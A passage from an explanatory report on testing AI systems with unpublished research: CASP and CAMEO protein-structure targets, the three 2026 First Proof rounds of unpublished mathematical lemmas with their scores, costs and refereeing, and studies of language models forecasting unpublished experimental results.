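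The supply of structures recovered. Based on the published totals, the first eleven rounds averaged about 77 targets each and the next five about 90, though these averages are rough because CASP does not always count the same way (it gives both 101 and "150+" for CASP16). The structures came from 48 groups in 14 countries in CASP15 and 56 groups in 15 countries in CASP16. One reason for the recovery may be the spread of cryo-EM, which produced 27 of the 93 structures assessed in CASP15 and 49 of the 101 in CASP16. Drug companies also contributed for the first time in CASP16, with data on 228 complexes of proteins and drug-like molecules.

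The organisers now have to persuade about 50 laboratories per round to contribute an average of two structures each. That is presumably more work than dealing with four large centres, but a single funding decision can no longer remove half the targets.

### Co-authorship as payment

As a reward, CASP invites laboratories that provide structures to co-author a paper in the special issue. The laboratories describe what is biologically important about their structures and judge whether the predictions captured it. The CASP15 paper on proteins covers 16 targets in this way. CASP therefore gets an opinion on the predictions from the people who know each protein best.

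Rebecca DuBois, a contributor to the CASP16 paper, had submitted three structures of antibodies bound to the same respiratory virus protein. Several groups predicted two of them very well, with top scores of about 0.87 out of 1 for the contact between antibody and protein. No group got the third right, and the best score was 0.625. DuBois checked the obvious explanations, such as a longer antibody loop or a smaller contact area, but neither fitted, and the reason remains unclear. Her checks showed that the failure was surprising, which an automatic score alone would not have done.

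A laboratory that submits a protein to CASP gives up little. It delays publication by a few weeks, often while it is still writing the paper. Competitors also learn which protein it is working on, but not the protein's structure. In many other fields, the question reveals more. A mathematician who submits an unpublished lemma shows everyone which intermediate step makes the larger proof work, and a rival could then finish the proof. Co-authorship might not make up for that.

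### CAMEO and CAPRI

CAMEO (Continuous Automated Model EvaluatiOn) applies the same idea every week without asking anyone to volunteer. The PDB publishes new structures weekly but releases their sequences slightly earlier. The platform sends these sequences to automatic prediction servers and scores their predictions when the structures appear (Robin, Haas and colleagues, 2021, *Continuous Automated Model EvaluatiOn (CAMEO)*). In September and October 2016, CAMEO released 41 targets it classed as hard, about five a week, according to *Accurate De Novo Prediction of Protein Contact Map by Ultra-Deep Learning Model*. About 30 servers took part at the time.

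A weekly test leaves assessors no time to study the results. *Data to knowledge* credits newer scores such as lDDT with making CAMEO possible. lDDT compares distances between nearby atoms within each structure, so a good prediction does not lose many points just because one part of the protein is at a different angle.

CAMEO can only use the structures that laboratories deposit each week, and it can't test methods that need human experts or several weeks of computing. *Beyond Single Chains* (Robin, Škrinjar and colleagues, 2025) describes CAMEO's shift from single proteins to complexes, made because AlphaFold 2 had left single proteins much less informative as tests.

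CAPRI (Critical Assessment of PRediction of Interactions) focuses on how proteins fit together and shares some rounds with CASP. *Impact of AlphaFold on structure prediction of protein complexes* reports on the joint round in 2022, which had 37 targets and 21,941 models. An average of about 70 groups attempted each target. Sharing targets gives two independent assessments of the same unpublished structure without extra work for the laboratory that supplied it.

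### What the rounds have shown

Progress at CASP was gradual for a long time. In 2007 Moult and colleagues estimated that predictions based on a known related structure had roughly doubled in quality since 1994, though the change from one round to the next was often modest. In 2020 AlphaFold 2 predicted many single-protein structures with close to experimental accuracy, and the median GDT_TS of the best predictions rose above 90. Predictions of protein complexes improved sharply two years later.

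The 2020 result was convincing because the entrants could not have seen the structures. John Moult, who co-founded CASP, told Scientific American that DeepMind had chosen a problem where it could show success or failure "in a clean way" (*DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team. Here’s why scientists aren’t alarmed*).

Old CASP targets cannot do the same for today's language models. Ouyang reports in *Frontier models fold proteins with recall, not reasoning* that frontier models recently beat the best automatic methods of early CASP rounds on an outside benchmark, under the same conditions. But those structures have been public for decades, and critics suspect the models memorised them. In December 2026, Zheng and colleagues reported in *Dream-Folding-Bench* that general coding agents predict structures reasonably well with access to databases of sequences and structures, and much worse without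 it. Neither result shows how well such an agent would predict a structure that nobody has released. A new CASP or CAMEO target would test that directly.

The CASP17 conference opened in Rome on 30 November 2026. That day, *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一* (毛 and 杨, 2026), an article for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, reported that a joint team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin had come first in several categories, including single proteins, complexes in general and immune complexes, such as an antibody bound to its target. The team's system, EnsembleFold, runs several prediction programs in parallel and selects the best candidate. The news came from the Tianjin centre itself. The article gives rankings but no accuracy figures, so it does not show whether predicting immune complexes, a major weakness in earlier rounds, is now close to solved.

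### How far the example carries over

CASP works partly because of how proteins are studied. Every target is the same kind of question, fully specified by a sequence that doesn't reveal the answer. The answer is a set of coordinates that a computer can score. Researchers already deposit their results in one archive, which can withhold them for a fixed time. In most fields, an organiser would have to write each question separately, agree on how to grade it and arrange secrecy with each author.

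CASP had trouble when it went beyond structures. In CASP6 it added predictions of what a protein does, but a lack of experimental data complicated the first evaluation. The organisers changed the format in CASP7 to emphasise a standard numbering system for enzymes, then decided to ask mainly about binding sites in CASP8. A separate programme, CAFA, also tests function prediction, as Bigler notes on a US government science site. A test of unpublished findings in ecology or psychology, for example, would probably have the same trouble from the start.

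CASP's way of handling targets that resemble known answers should be easier to copy. Even when a protein is new, the PDB may already contain a close relative that predictors can use as a template. In CASP7 the organisers assessed these targets separately from those with no usable template. They also compared the best predictions with a baseline, the best model that could be built from the single closest known structure. Most of the predictions beat it, by more than 10% for seven targets, compared with four in CASP6 and none in CASP5. An examiner using unpublished research could likewise score the answer that the nearest published paper suggests and report how much the AI model improves on it.

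Even this becomes difficult when the public material is large and varied. The drug-company data in CASP16 came from well-studied proteins, and the PDB already held fragments resembling many of the compounds. Kryshtafovych and colleagues think this probably helped the predictors, and they cite another study in which accuracy fell sharply for novel complexes.

### Asking for what AlphaFold 3 gets wrong

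CASP's questions can stop being useful even if nobody leaks the answers. Prediction accuracy for single proteins barely changed between 2022 and 2024, and Kryshtafovych and colleagues think predictions for most of them already match the experimental structures about as closely as experimental error allows. We would therefore learn little from further rounds on typical proteins, because scores would be high.

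The CASP17 organisers therefore asked for structures that current programs find hard, including immune complexes, RNA without known relatives, and very large proteins. Their rule of thumb is that a target is probably too easy if AlphaFold 3 can model it well.

This makes each round more useful for finding weaknesses, but it can also hide progress. Suppose a program gets 95% of easy targets right and 60% of hard ones. In a round with equal numbers of each, it scores 77.5%. If the next round has only hard targets and the program now gets 70% of them right, its score falls to 70% despite the improvement. Smaller shifts in difficulty matter too. Predictions of complexes seemed to improve slightly from CASP15 to CASP16, but the assessor found that part of the gain might come from easier targets.

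Where possible, CASP's assessors repeat the previous round's measures alongside any new ones. In CASP16 they also used public versions of AlphaFold 2 and AlphaFold 3 as fixed baselines. AlphaFold 2 is the better baseline from now on, because selecting targets that AlphaFold 3 fails on puts AlphaFold 3 at a disadvantage. CASP could also include a random sample of newly solved structures in every round, whatever their difficulty, and report the results for that sample separately.

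The narrower focus also reduces the supply. The organisers acknowledge that good targets are harder to obtain than in the past, although laboratories still solve plenty of structures. During the 2026 season, CASP (2026) listed 31 protein targets, 35 RNA targets and 5 that combine proteins with RNA or DNA. All 95 assessed targets in CASP7 were proteins.

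## Three rounds of First Proof: mathematicians' unpublished lemmas as a test

A computer can score the shapes that CASP entrants predict, but most questions in research mathematics require a proof, which a person has to read. First Proof, which a group of mathematicians set up in December 2025, has nevertheless run three rounds of ten questions each, in February, June and October 2026. All thirty questions came from mathematicians who had found an answer but not yet made it public. This is the most direct trial so far of using unpublished research to test general AI systems.

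### February: ten encrypted answers

Abouzaid and colleagues took most of the first ten questions from lemmas in larger papers they were still writing. Each question had a proof of about five pages or less, a limit they chose to suit the AI systems of the time. They posted the questions with encrypted answers, which fixed the answers without revealing them, and released the answers about a week later, on 13 February. Until then, anyone could try any AI system on the questions, with full use of the web.

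The organisers asked participants to share complete transcripts but did not grade the proofs or check how much help the AI systems had received, which made the results hard to interpret. According to the Harvard Mathematics Department, some solutions were nearly impossible to check, and in some cases nobody could tell how far mathematicians had guided the AI. Scientific American's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* reports that companies' internal systems did far better than their public models, but the same doubts apply to those results.

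### June: the organisers run the test

The second round was much stricter. In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) describe collecting problems with unpublished proofs of at most eight pages. Contributors agreed not to discuss their problem with any AI system unless its provider had undertaken not to store the text (zero data retention). Before the test, they also wrote a statement about what was new in the proof and how hard it had been to find. Another specialist then checked each human proof.

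The organisers ran every system themselves between 28 May and 1 June. Each system started on a fresh cloud machine, received all ten problems and had 24 hours to return its proofs, with no human help. The systems could use the internet, since the answers were not on it. The test sent the questions, but not the human proofs, to the companies' servers, and the organisers published everything on 10 June anyway.

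Four systems took part. OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro received a single prompt for each problem. The other three were harnesses that academic teams built around commercial models: ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich and Aarhus University), the UCLA Moonshot Harness and Princeton's Momus.

| System | Problems passed | Cost of the run |
|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | 6 | $3,186 |
| UCLA Moonshot Harness | 5 | $4,799 |
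| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 5 | $117 |
| Momus | 1 | about $1,014 |

Together, the systems solved seven of the ten problems. UCLA's harness solved the same five problems as plain ChatGPT 5.5 Pro but cost 41 times as much. The Momus team reported that technical faults had corrupted parts of its run.

*ProofCouncil* (Schmitt, Gehrunger and colleagues, 2026) explains how the best system works. One copy of GPT-5.5 Pro, the author model, writes a proof, a second criticises it, and the first revises. The author model can also consult a "council" of models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, or ask another agent to run calculations. Every three rounds, a new critic with no memory of the discussion takes over. The system accepts a proof only if the author model and a fresh critic both judge it complete. On Problem 10, the critic that had followed the discussion accepted the draft seven times, and fresh critics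 rejected it every time. The referees later agreed that it was incomplete.

The time mathematicians had spent on a problem was a poor guide to how hard it would be for the AI systems. Problem 6, about a kind of algebraic structure built from a tree, took two mathematicians four to five months of serious work. Two of the three systems that returned an answer solved it, one of them, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, for $11. Problem 4, in geometry, took Larry Guth about two weeks at a third of his working time, but no system made substantial progress on it. Organisers therefore can't make rounds equally difficult by matching the hours that the original research took.

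Lauren Williams, one of the organisers, said in *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (Castelvecchi, 2026) that the unsolved problems tended to be further from published work, either in their subject or in the ideas used in their proofs.

### What it took to grade 39 proofs

The four systems returned 39 solutions, with none from ProofCouncil for Problem 6. About 30 specialists met at Harvard for two days to referee them, and two or three read each solution. The organisers replaced the systems' names with animal names, such as Ocelot and Badger, so that the referees didn't know which system wrote each solution.

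Referees gave each solution one of four verdicts: essentially flawless, minor revisions, major revisions or reject. The first two counted as a pass. To separate minor from major errors, the organisers asked referees whether they would trust a specialist to make the correction without anyone checking it. A correct and comprehensible proof could not be rated below minor revisions, however badly it was written or referenced.

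Two days for 30 people comes to about one and a half expert days per solution. Abouzaid named the difficulty of checking the solutions as one of the round's main findings, according to Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences. The AI systems often proved routine steps in great detail and passed quickly over the hard ones. For Problem 4, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro quoted a theorem that was practically the statement it had to prove, and attributed it to an earlier paper by Guth that contains no such theorem. Its proof for Problem 5 contained an error that non-specialists would have struggled to find. It cited a real result but claimed that the result held everywhere, when it holds only "almost everywhere", a technical term that allows for exceptions.

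The referees disagreed over pass or fail for only one of the 39 solutions, according to the full list of recommendations in *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). They worked in the same building and could ask each other for mathematical clarification, so their judgements were not fully independent. Still, the pass mark seems to have been clear enough to apply consistently.

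AI models were less reliable as graders. ProofCouncil's critic accepted a proof for Problem 8 that depended on an unproved claim. When Schmitt and colleagues showed the proof to GPT-5.5 Pro, it found part of the weakness but recommended only minor revisions. It changed its recommendation to major revisions after seeing the human solution, and agreed that the central claim was unproved after reading the referees' reports.

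The critic also rejected every draft of ProofCouncil's answer to Problem 3, which all three referees passed, judging the mathematics correct and new. The problem is to find the probabilities for which a certain inequality always holds. Its authors had proved the inequality only for probabilities up to 10⁻⁴⁶. ProofCouncil proved it for a different set of values and found counterexamples for most values above one third. A grader who only compared this result with the authors' would probably have failed it.

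### The paper Möbius band

Problem 2 came from Richard Schwartz of Brown University. If you give a strip of paper a half-twist and join its ends, you get a Möbius band. If the strip is too short for its width, you can't do this without crumpling the paper or making it pass through itself. In 1977 Benjamin Halpern and Charles Weaver conjectured that the strip must be more than √3 (about 1.73) times as long as it is wide. Schwartz proved this in a paper published in 2025, after about four years of intermittent work.

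For First Proof, Schwartz replaced the paper strip with a strip of triangles that can change size and shape. Each triangle must shrink along its side on the edge of the strip and stretch along its other two sides. The task was to prove that √3 is still the limit, by showing that no shorter strip works and constructing bands whose ratio is as close to √3 as you like.

Before the test, Schwartz said that a good graduate student who knew the earlier proof could solve the problem fairly quickly, while someone who didn't might need years. The earlier theorem applies only to paper that doesn't stretch, so an AI system could not simply quote it. The system would have to find its own proof, or recognise that the old one was relevant and adapt it. Schwartz added that a correct solution unlike the published one would be wildly impressive.

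Three of the four systems solved the problem, all by translating Schwartz's proof. ProofCouncil followed Schwartz's paper line by line in places, with the same terminology and letter labels, but never cited it. UCLA's harness cited two older papers on the subject but not Schwartz's. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro cited Schwartz's paper only as background to the second part, although it had borrowed the first part from it. Momus failed because it applied the old theorem directly, which Schwartz had ruled out.

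The organisers wrote that a journal would probably have rejected ProofCouncil's solution at once for this if a human had submitted it. It passed under the rules because the mathematics was correct. It was also somewhat original, since its construction for the second part used only six triangles and surprised the referees.

Schwartz, who contributed the problem, described this nearby-answer leakage in advance, so anyone who reads the statement can see what the problem tests. But the pass counts as much as ProofCouncil's on Problem 5, which concerns an equation with random noise. There the system took a different route from the human authors and proved a somewhat stronger intermediate result. An overall score of six out of ten combines both kinds of success. Separate scores for problems with and without a closely related published result would be more informative, as CASP did with its targets.

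### Whether the best score was six or seven

Published accounts of the June round disagree about ProofCouncil's score. The organisers' verdicts add up to six passes, and Castelvecchi reports six, as do Schmitt and colleagues. Scientific American reports "six or seven" and attributes the uncertainty to solutions on the edge of the minor-revisions category. In October, First Proof (2026) announced that ProofCouncil had solved nine problems, two more than in the previous round, which implies a June score of seven.

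The seventh is most likely Problem 6. ProofCouncil returned nothing for it because OpenAI's servers repeatedly returned errors. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, the model ProofCouncil mainly relied on, solved the problem, and the organisers thought ProofCouncil would plausibly have solved it too. Borderline verdicts are a less convincing explanation, because every referee who read one of ProofCouncil's failed solutions recommended major revisions or rejection.

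The referees' verdicts support a score of six out of ten, or six out of nine excluding the problem the system never got to answer. The October result was therefore an improvement of three passes, one of which may have come only from the servers working this time.

### How screening lowers scores

In late April, before the June test, contributors tried their candidate problems on GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, with a limit of 30 minutes per attempt. Gilbert, in *First Proof, Second Proof*, recalls about 20 candidates. The contributors wanted to confirm that a model could understand each problem, and that neither a standard method nor a closely related published proof would solve it. This ruled out two candidates, one because a model immediately reduced it to a known result, and the other because a model found a paper that quickly led to the answer. None of the models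 solved any of the ten problems that went into the test.

Screening items on existing models before choosing which to use is a sensible protection against leakage, but it also lowers scores if it removes the problems that current models can solve. Suppose an organiser has 20 candidate lemmas and drops the 8 that the screening model can solve. The best system available could have solved 11 of the original 20, including those 8, so it now gets 3 out of the remaining 12. A year later, the organiser collects 20 lemmas of the same difficulty and screens them with a newer model, which can solve 11. The best system can now solve 14.

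| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 20 | 20 |
| Dropped because the screening model solved them | 8 | 11 |
| Kept for the test | 12 | 9 |
| Solved by the best system in the test | 3 | 3 |
| Published score | 25% | 33% |
| Score without screening | 55% | 70% |

The published scores greatly underestimate how many such lemmas AI can prove, and they depend on which model the organiser used for screening. If the organiser had used the first year's screening model both times, the score would have risen from 25% to 50%.

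Readers can undo the effect if they know what share of the candidates the screening model solved. Call this *q*, and the published score *s*. If the tested system can solve everything that the screening model can, then

share of all candidates solved = *q* + (1 − *q*) × *s*

For the first year this gives 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.25 = 0.55.

Dropping two problems probably had little direct effect on the results of First Proof's June round. If they had stayed in and ProofCouncil had solved both, it would have scored 8 out of 12 (67%) instead of 6 out of 10 (60%). However, the organisers had also asked for problems that need a non-standard insight, so contributors may have held back easier ones before any were tested on a model.

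The screening may also have affected some systems more than others. Momus ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had already failed all ten problems in April. Nobody had tried the problems on ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, because OpenAI did not offer it with zero data retention. This could explain part of the gap between Momus's one pass and ChatGPT's five, though a harness can do better than its base model. Future organisers could include a few unscreened problems in each round and report those results separately.

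### October: nine out of ten

The third round allowed human proofs of up to 12 pages. First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) lists five systems, and this time Anthropic entered one. Referees scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately, so a correct proof with missing citations no longer received the same grade as a well-referenced one. According to Jiang and colleagues, correctness scores ran from −1 to 1, and an average of 0.5 or more counted as correct.

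| System | Base model | Problems correct |
|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | mainly GPT-6 Astra | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | none (a single model) | 7 |
| MerLean | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 |
| Siege (Anthropic) | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 |
| Humanize | Kimi K3 | 0 |

At least one system solved each of the ten problems. GPT-6 Astra cost $36 for the whole set and ProofCouncil cost $1,888. ProofCouncil solved two more problems than GPT-6 Astra did alone, at an extra cost of over $900 each. First Proof raises the concern that access to computing could become a barrier to basic research in mathematics. A harness does not always help, since MerLean also used GPT-6 Astra but solved fewer problems than the model did alone. GPT-6 Astra also solved, by itself, the one problem that ProofCouncil failed, which was in geometry.

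First Proof introduced negative scores for wrong answers and gave zero for missing ones, to encourage systems to decline a problem rather than answer it wrongly. If a correct proof earned 1 and a wrong one −1, answering would raise a system's expected score only when its chance of being right was above 50%. Siege declined five problems and got three of the other five right, a success rate of 60%. GPT-6 Astra got 70% on the full set, so Siege's answers were no more reliable than Astra's even though Siege declined half the problems.

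Citations had improved but were still a weakness. The referees considered them adequate in four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions and seven of ProofCouncil's. A third of ProofCouncil's solutions received a negative average score for exposition.

Humanize was the first entrant built on an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. Its proofs cost about $2,000 in total, and all of them contained major errors. The reviewers thought it generally less capable than GPT-5.2 Pro, the leading model of December 2025. That would put it at least ten months behind the leading models, whereas Epoch AI had measured a lag of about four months on general benchmarks. The result comes from one model in one harness, though, and the model might have done better in a different harness.

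The increase from six to nine is hard to interpret precisely because ten problems are too few for small differences to mean much, the October problems may have been easier or harder for AI than those in June, and the grading method had changed. Running the June version of ProofCouncil on the October set could have provided a fixed baseline, as AlphaFold 2 does at CASP. Still, a plain model answered more problems in October than any harness had in June, for about 1% of what ProofCouncil had cost then. Differences between the two problem sets are unlikely to explain this alone.

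### Ansatz: ten out of ten, three months later

Other teams can run the problems after publication, and some report higher scores. Jiang and colleagues, mostly at UCLA, tested a new harness called Ansatz on the June problems and recorded ten passes out of ten. Ansatz stores accepted statements and failed attempts in a shared record, so that it can return to a problem after a long search. This may well make it a better system than any of the June entrants, but its score is not comparable with theirs for several reasons:

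- Timing. The team ran the test from 13 to 17 September, when the solutions had been public for three months. Web search was off, but the problems counted as unseen only if every stage of training for the main model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had ended before 10 June.
- Effort. Official entrants had 24 hours and no human help. Ansatz solved eight problems in its first attempt, and the team then continued the other two without the original time limit. One of these continuations ran for about 27 hours. For the other, the operators made the system consult on its strategy before it resumed.
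- Grading. A language model checked the proofs, and other sessions compared the results with the published answers. The organisers' referees did not grade them.
- Partial credit. Nine of the ten passes were for complete solutions, according to the model that checked them. The tenth was for a partial answer to Problem 3. This is less generous than it sounds, because the referees had also passed ProofCouncil's partial answer.

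The team's experiments show how much the choice of grader matters. In one version of Ansatz, the agents that wrote the arguments also reviewed them and rejected only 3 of 831 submissions. A fresh reviewer then examined 206 of the accepted submissions and rejected 20, so one problem that the team had initially marked as solved no longer counted.

Ansatz also scored nine out of ten on the October problems, solving the same nine as ProofCouncil. Jiang and colleagues state that the two results come from different assessment procedures and do not establish a ranking.

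The June problems are no longer a fresh test for any model whose training includes the solutions. They are still useful for comparing versions of one harness that share a base model, as Jiang and colleagues did with the harness Ansatz. When they removed individual parts of it, the score fell to between six and eight. Those versions also had fewer agents and stopped under different rules, so the removed parts may not account for all of the drop.

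### Company money and unreleased models

The first round had no funding. For the second, the organisers set up a non-profit foundation and asked for unrestricted donations from companies whose systems they might test. OpenAI and Anthropic both gave money, although only OpenAI entered that round. The foundation also received grants from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the AI for Math Fund. Google.org and DARPA, the US defence research agency, became supporters in October.

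AI companies help fund the test of their own models, which could bias the results. Part of the money goes to the referees as modest research funding. The organisers do not pay themselves from company donations, and they asked problem contributors not to work or consult for AI companies from March to September 2026. They also sought separate money from foundations to test academic systems. Anonymous grading makes it hard for a referee to favour a donor, and anyone can check the verdicts because the organisers publish the proofs and the referees' reports. These safeguards protect individual grades well, but they do less to address the foundation's dependence on donors who could stop giving if they disliked the results, which is why the grants from other sources matter.

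First Proof tests only models that the public can use, or harnesses built on them, and entrants must agree to have their outputs and logs published. In June these rules excluded Google's Aletheia, a system built for mathematics, and the full version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos. Kevin Barreto, a mathematician at Cambridge who runs informal AI tests, told Castelvecchi that it would have been good to test the companies' internal models to find out where the frontier really was. Williams answered in Scientific American that a public service needs to test what the public can use.

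Both positions are reasonable, but they lead to different tests. Working mathematicians can use First Proof's results to judge what to expect from a system available now. The results are much less informative about the strongest models, which a government assessing risk would want to know about, and February's results suggest that the gap between available models and the strongest ones can be large. A company can try its internal model on the problems once they are public, but the result then has the same weaknesses as Ansatz's. The organisers could include unreleased models and keep their main safeguards if a company gave them access before publication and let them run the test themselves. The company would also have to accept that the results become public, and some may refuse.

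First Proof plans its fourth round for the first half of January 2027. It will test open-weight and frontier systems separately, to learn more about how the open-weight ones fail. The frontier systems will probably need harder problems, since every problem in the October round was solved. One way to get harder problems is to allow longer proofs, and the limit has already risen from five pages to twelve. But longer proofs take referees more time to check.

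## Controlled studies: can models predict results they cannot have read?

Forecasts are much quicker to grade than proofs. The model receives the design of a study (who took part, what the researchers changed, what they measured) and predicts the outcome, which the researchers know but have not published. For the heat-resistant enzyme, the model might be asked how many degrees of tolerance the mutation adds. A short program can then compare its number with the laboratory's.

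Because nobody checks the reasoning, a lucky guess scores as well as a well-founded prediction. A score therefore means little unless readers know the base rate, or how often each kind of outcome occurs. If 80 of 100 treatments improve the outcome, a program that always answers "improves" scores 80%. Readers also need a human baseline, since 60% is a good score if specialists get 50% but a poor one if they get 90%.

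### Seventy survey experiments

The best-known study of this kind is *Large Language Models Can Predict the Results of Social Science Experiments*, which Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues published in Nature in 2026. They collected 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans, with 119,330 participants in total. Every experiment was preregistered, meaning that the researchers had filed their plans in advance. The experiments measured 469 treatment effects, each of which is the difference in average answers between people who saw a message and people who saw a different one or none.

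The economist Steve Bickley explains that the team described a hypothetical respondent to GPT-4, showed it the message and the survey question, and asked how that person would answer. It then predicted the effects by comparing the simulated answers across conditions, rather than asking GPT-4 for the effects directly. If simulated readers of a vaccination message average 3.8 on a five-point scale and simulated non-readers average 3.5, the predicted effect is 0.3 points.

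In a 2024 working paper, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues reported a correlation of 0.85 between GPT-4's predicted effects and the actual effects, where 1 is a perfect match. The correlation was 0.90 for unpublished studies that could not have been in GPT-4's training data. The *Nature* version uses a slightly different set of experiments, so these figures may not apply to it exactly. It also reports a strong correlation, which stayed high for studies that were not public by the model's training cutoff.

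A high correlation shows that the model ranks effects well, but not that it gets their size right. If the true effects are 1, 2 and 3 points and the model predicts 2, 4 and 6, the correlation is perfect even though every prediction is double the true effect. GPT-4's predicted effects were about twice as large as the real ones, according to Bickley. A researcher could use such predictions to choose between two messages, but would have to shrink them before using them to decide how many participants a study needs.

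GPT-4 was about as accurate as the pooled forecasts of human participants, and combining the two worked better than either alone. Its predictions correlated less strongly with the 606 effects in a second set of 15 megastudies (large experiments that compare many treatments at once), but still about as strongly as pooled expert forecasts did. One possible reason for the weaker correlation is that the treatments in a megastudy often share a goal, so their effects are similar in size and hard to rank.

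GPT-4 dates from 2023, so these results are limited evidence of what current models can do. The ability to predict results may also have appeared quite suddenly. In *Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science study?*, Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024) compared forecasts for one large experiment on emotions, gender and social perceptions. The correlation with the actual effects was 0.07 for GPT-3.5, 0.89 for GPT-4 and 0.87 for 119 human experts.

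### Current models on economics experiments

In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) tested much newer models by asking them directly for the size of each effect. The questions came from plans that economists had filed in public registries, and the answers came from papers that first appeared in 2026, after the models' stated cutoffs. The models had no web access or other tools.

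The main sample has 1,459 questions from 36 papers. Only 862 of these questions, from 21 papers, were late enough to test GPT-6 Astra, whose stated cutoff is 30 April 2026. Its median error on them was 0.053 standard deviations, or about 0.8 points on an IQ scale with a standard deviation of 15.

This is less impressive than it sounds, because most of the true effects were also small and the simple benchmarks did fairly well too. The table gives the mean squared error for the same 21 papers. Lower is better, and large misses are penalised heavily.

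| Forecaster | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.0213 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0226 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.0226 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0233 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.0235 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.0299 |
| Average effect in the other papers | 0.0348 |
| Always zero | 0.0400 |

Every model beat both benchmarks, and Astra's error was 39% lower than the better benchmark's. Vivalt did not collect human forecasts for these questions, so we don't know whether economists would have done as well.

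The differences among the five best models are too small to rank them. When Vivalt ran the same questions through Claude Fable 5 a second time, on a larger set of 32 papers, the model's error fell from 0.0323 to 0.0296. That change is bigger than the gap between first and fifth place in the table. The answers are also noisy, because each study measured its effect on a limited sample. Where the size of this noise is known, removing it lowers Astra's error from 0.0236 to 0.0145, so no forecaster could have avoided nearly 40% of that error.

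Adding questions from the same papers would not help much. Three of the 21 papers supplied 611 of the 862 questions, and answers to questions about the same experiment tend to be right or wrong together. Vivalt gives each paper equal weight for this reason. A programme to track the strongest models with such forecasts would need many more studies.

Vivalt took thorough precautions against leaks. She excluded any paper with even one result that had appeared earlier, and found such disclosures in seminar abstracts, a conference abstract, presentation slides and a programme report. She excluded another paper because one of its authors had described a similar finding in the media. She also required the models to report any result they recalled. They reported none for the papers she kept, but recognised some results from papers she had excluded. When she removed up to half of the papers, starting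 with those a model had predicted best, the models still beat the average of the remaining papers. However, Astra's sample starts the day after its stated cutoff, which leaves no margin if the developer's date is slightly wrong.

Most of these models also estimated their uncertainty realistically. For each effect, they gave a range meant to contain the result 80% of the time. For five of the six models, between 75% and 83% of results fell within the range, compared with only 65% for GPT-5.1.

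### Predicting the results of AI research

*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* reports a rare test on ideas that had never been public. Its system picked the better method in 21 of 33 pairs (63.6%, Wilson 95% confidence interval 47% to 78%). The system could therefore be anywhere from no better than chance to about as good as a strong specialist.

Narrowing the margin to five points either way would require about 350 pairs. At 103.4 hours of work per idea, that is over 36,000 hours, or roughly 20 years of one researcher's time.

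The paper also doesn't report how often the new ideas beat the existing methods. If they lost in 21 of the 33 pairs, someone who always bet against the new idea would have scored as well as the system. Human experts attempted only a different set of 45 pairs, taken from published papers. The majority vote of five specialists was right on 48.9% of those and the system on 64.4%, a difference of seven pairs.

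The system was a version of GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on 6,000 earlier comparisons and connected to a search tool for older papers. It scored 77% on the full set of published pairs, while plain GPT-4.1 scored 51.9%. Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) found something similar in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*. After fine-tuning, a small model with 8 billion weights got 77.1% of comparisons right, against 61.1% for GPT-5. Their main test covers the same years as its training data, so GPT-5 may even have been trained on some of the papers.

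Fine-tuning helps in social science too. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues trained models on 2.9 million answers from 210 past experiments, which improved the models' predictions for entirely new experiments. A high forecasting score may therefore reflect practice on this kind of question rather than general scientific ability. Organisers should report scores for specially trained systems separately and expect developers to train on used questions once they are public.

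Researchers can also run new experiments to produce results that models cannot have read. Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, had three AI models propose and carry out changes to programs for eight old machine-learning competitions. They asked for half of the changes to improve the program's score and half to worsen it, so that always predicting an improvement would not work. This process produced 269 usable experiments. Five models then predicted the new score from each program and the proposed change.

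| Model | Variation explained (R²) | Right direction |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.49 | 82% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.41 | 78% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.38 | 76% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.18 | 72% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.13 | 69% |

R² is the share of the variation in a model's predictions that the actual outcomes account for. The three leading models had a clearly higher R² than the open-weight GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3. Nobody had run these exact experiments before, so their scores could not have been in any training data. But the competitions are public and years old, and discussions of what worked in them may have given away part of the answer. R² also varied greatly by task. Opus 5.5 reached 0.94 for detecting abusive comments but 0.39 for identifying dog breeds.

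Bansal and colleagues conclude that all five models underestimate large changes. Where the true change was two units, for example, Opus 5.5 predicted about 1.2 on average. A careful forecaster should do this to some extent, because the best guess under uncertainty is often closer to the average than the outcome is. But when Opus 5.5 predicted a change of a given size, the actual change was on average about 80% as large (its R² divided by the slope of its fitted line, 0.49 / 0.61). By this measure its predictions were slightly too large, as GPT-4's were in the survey experiments.

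### Physics, biology and chemistry

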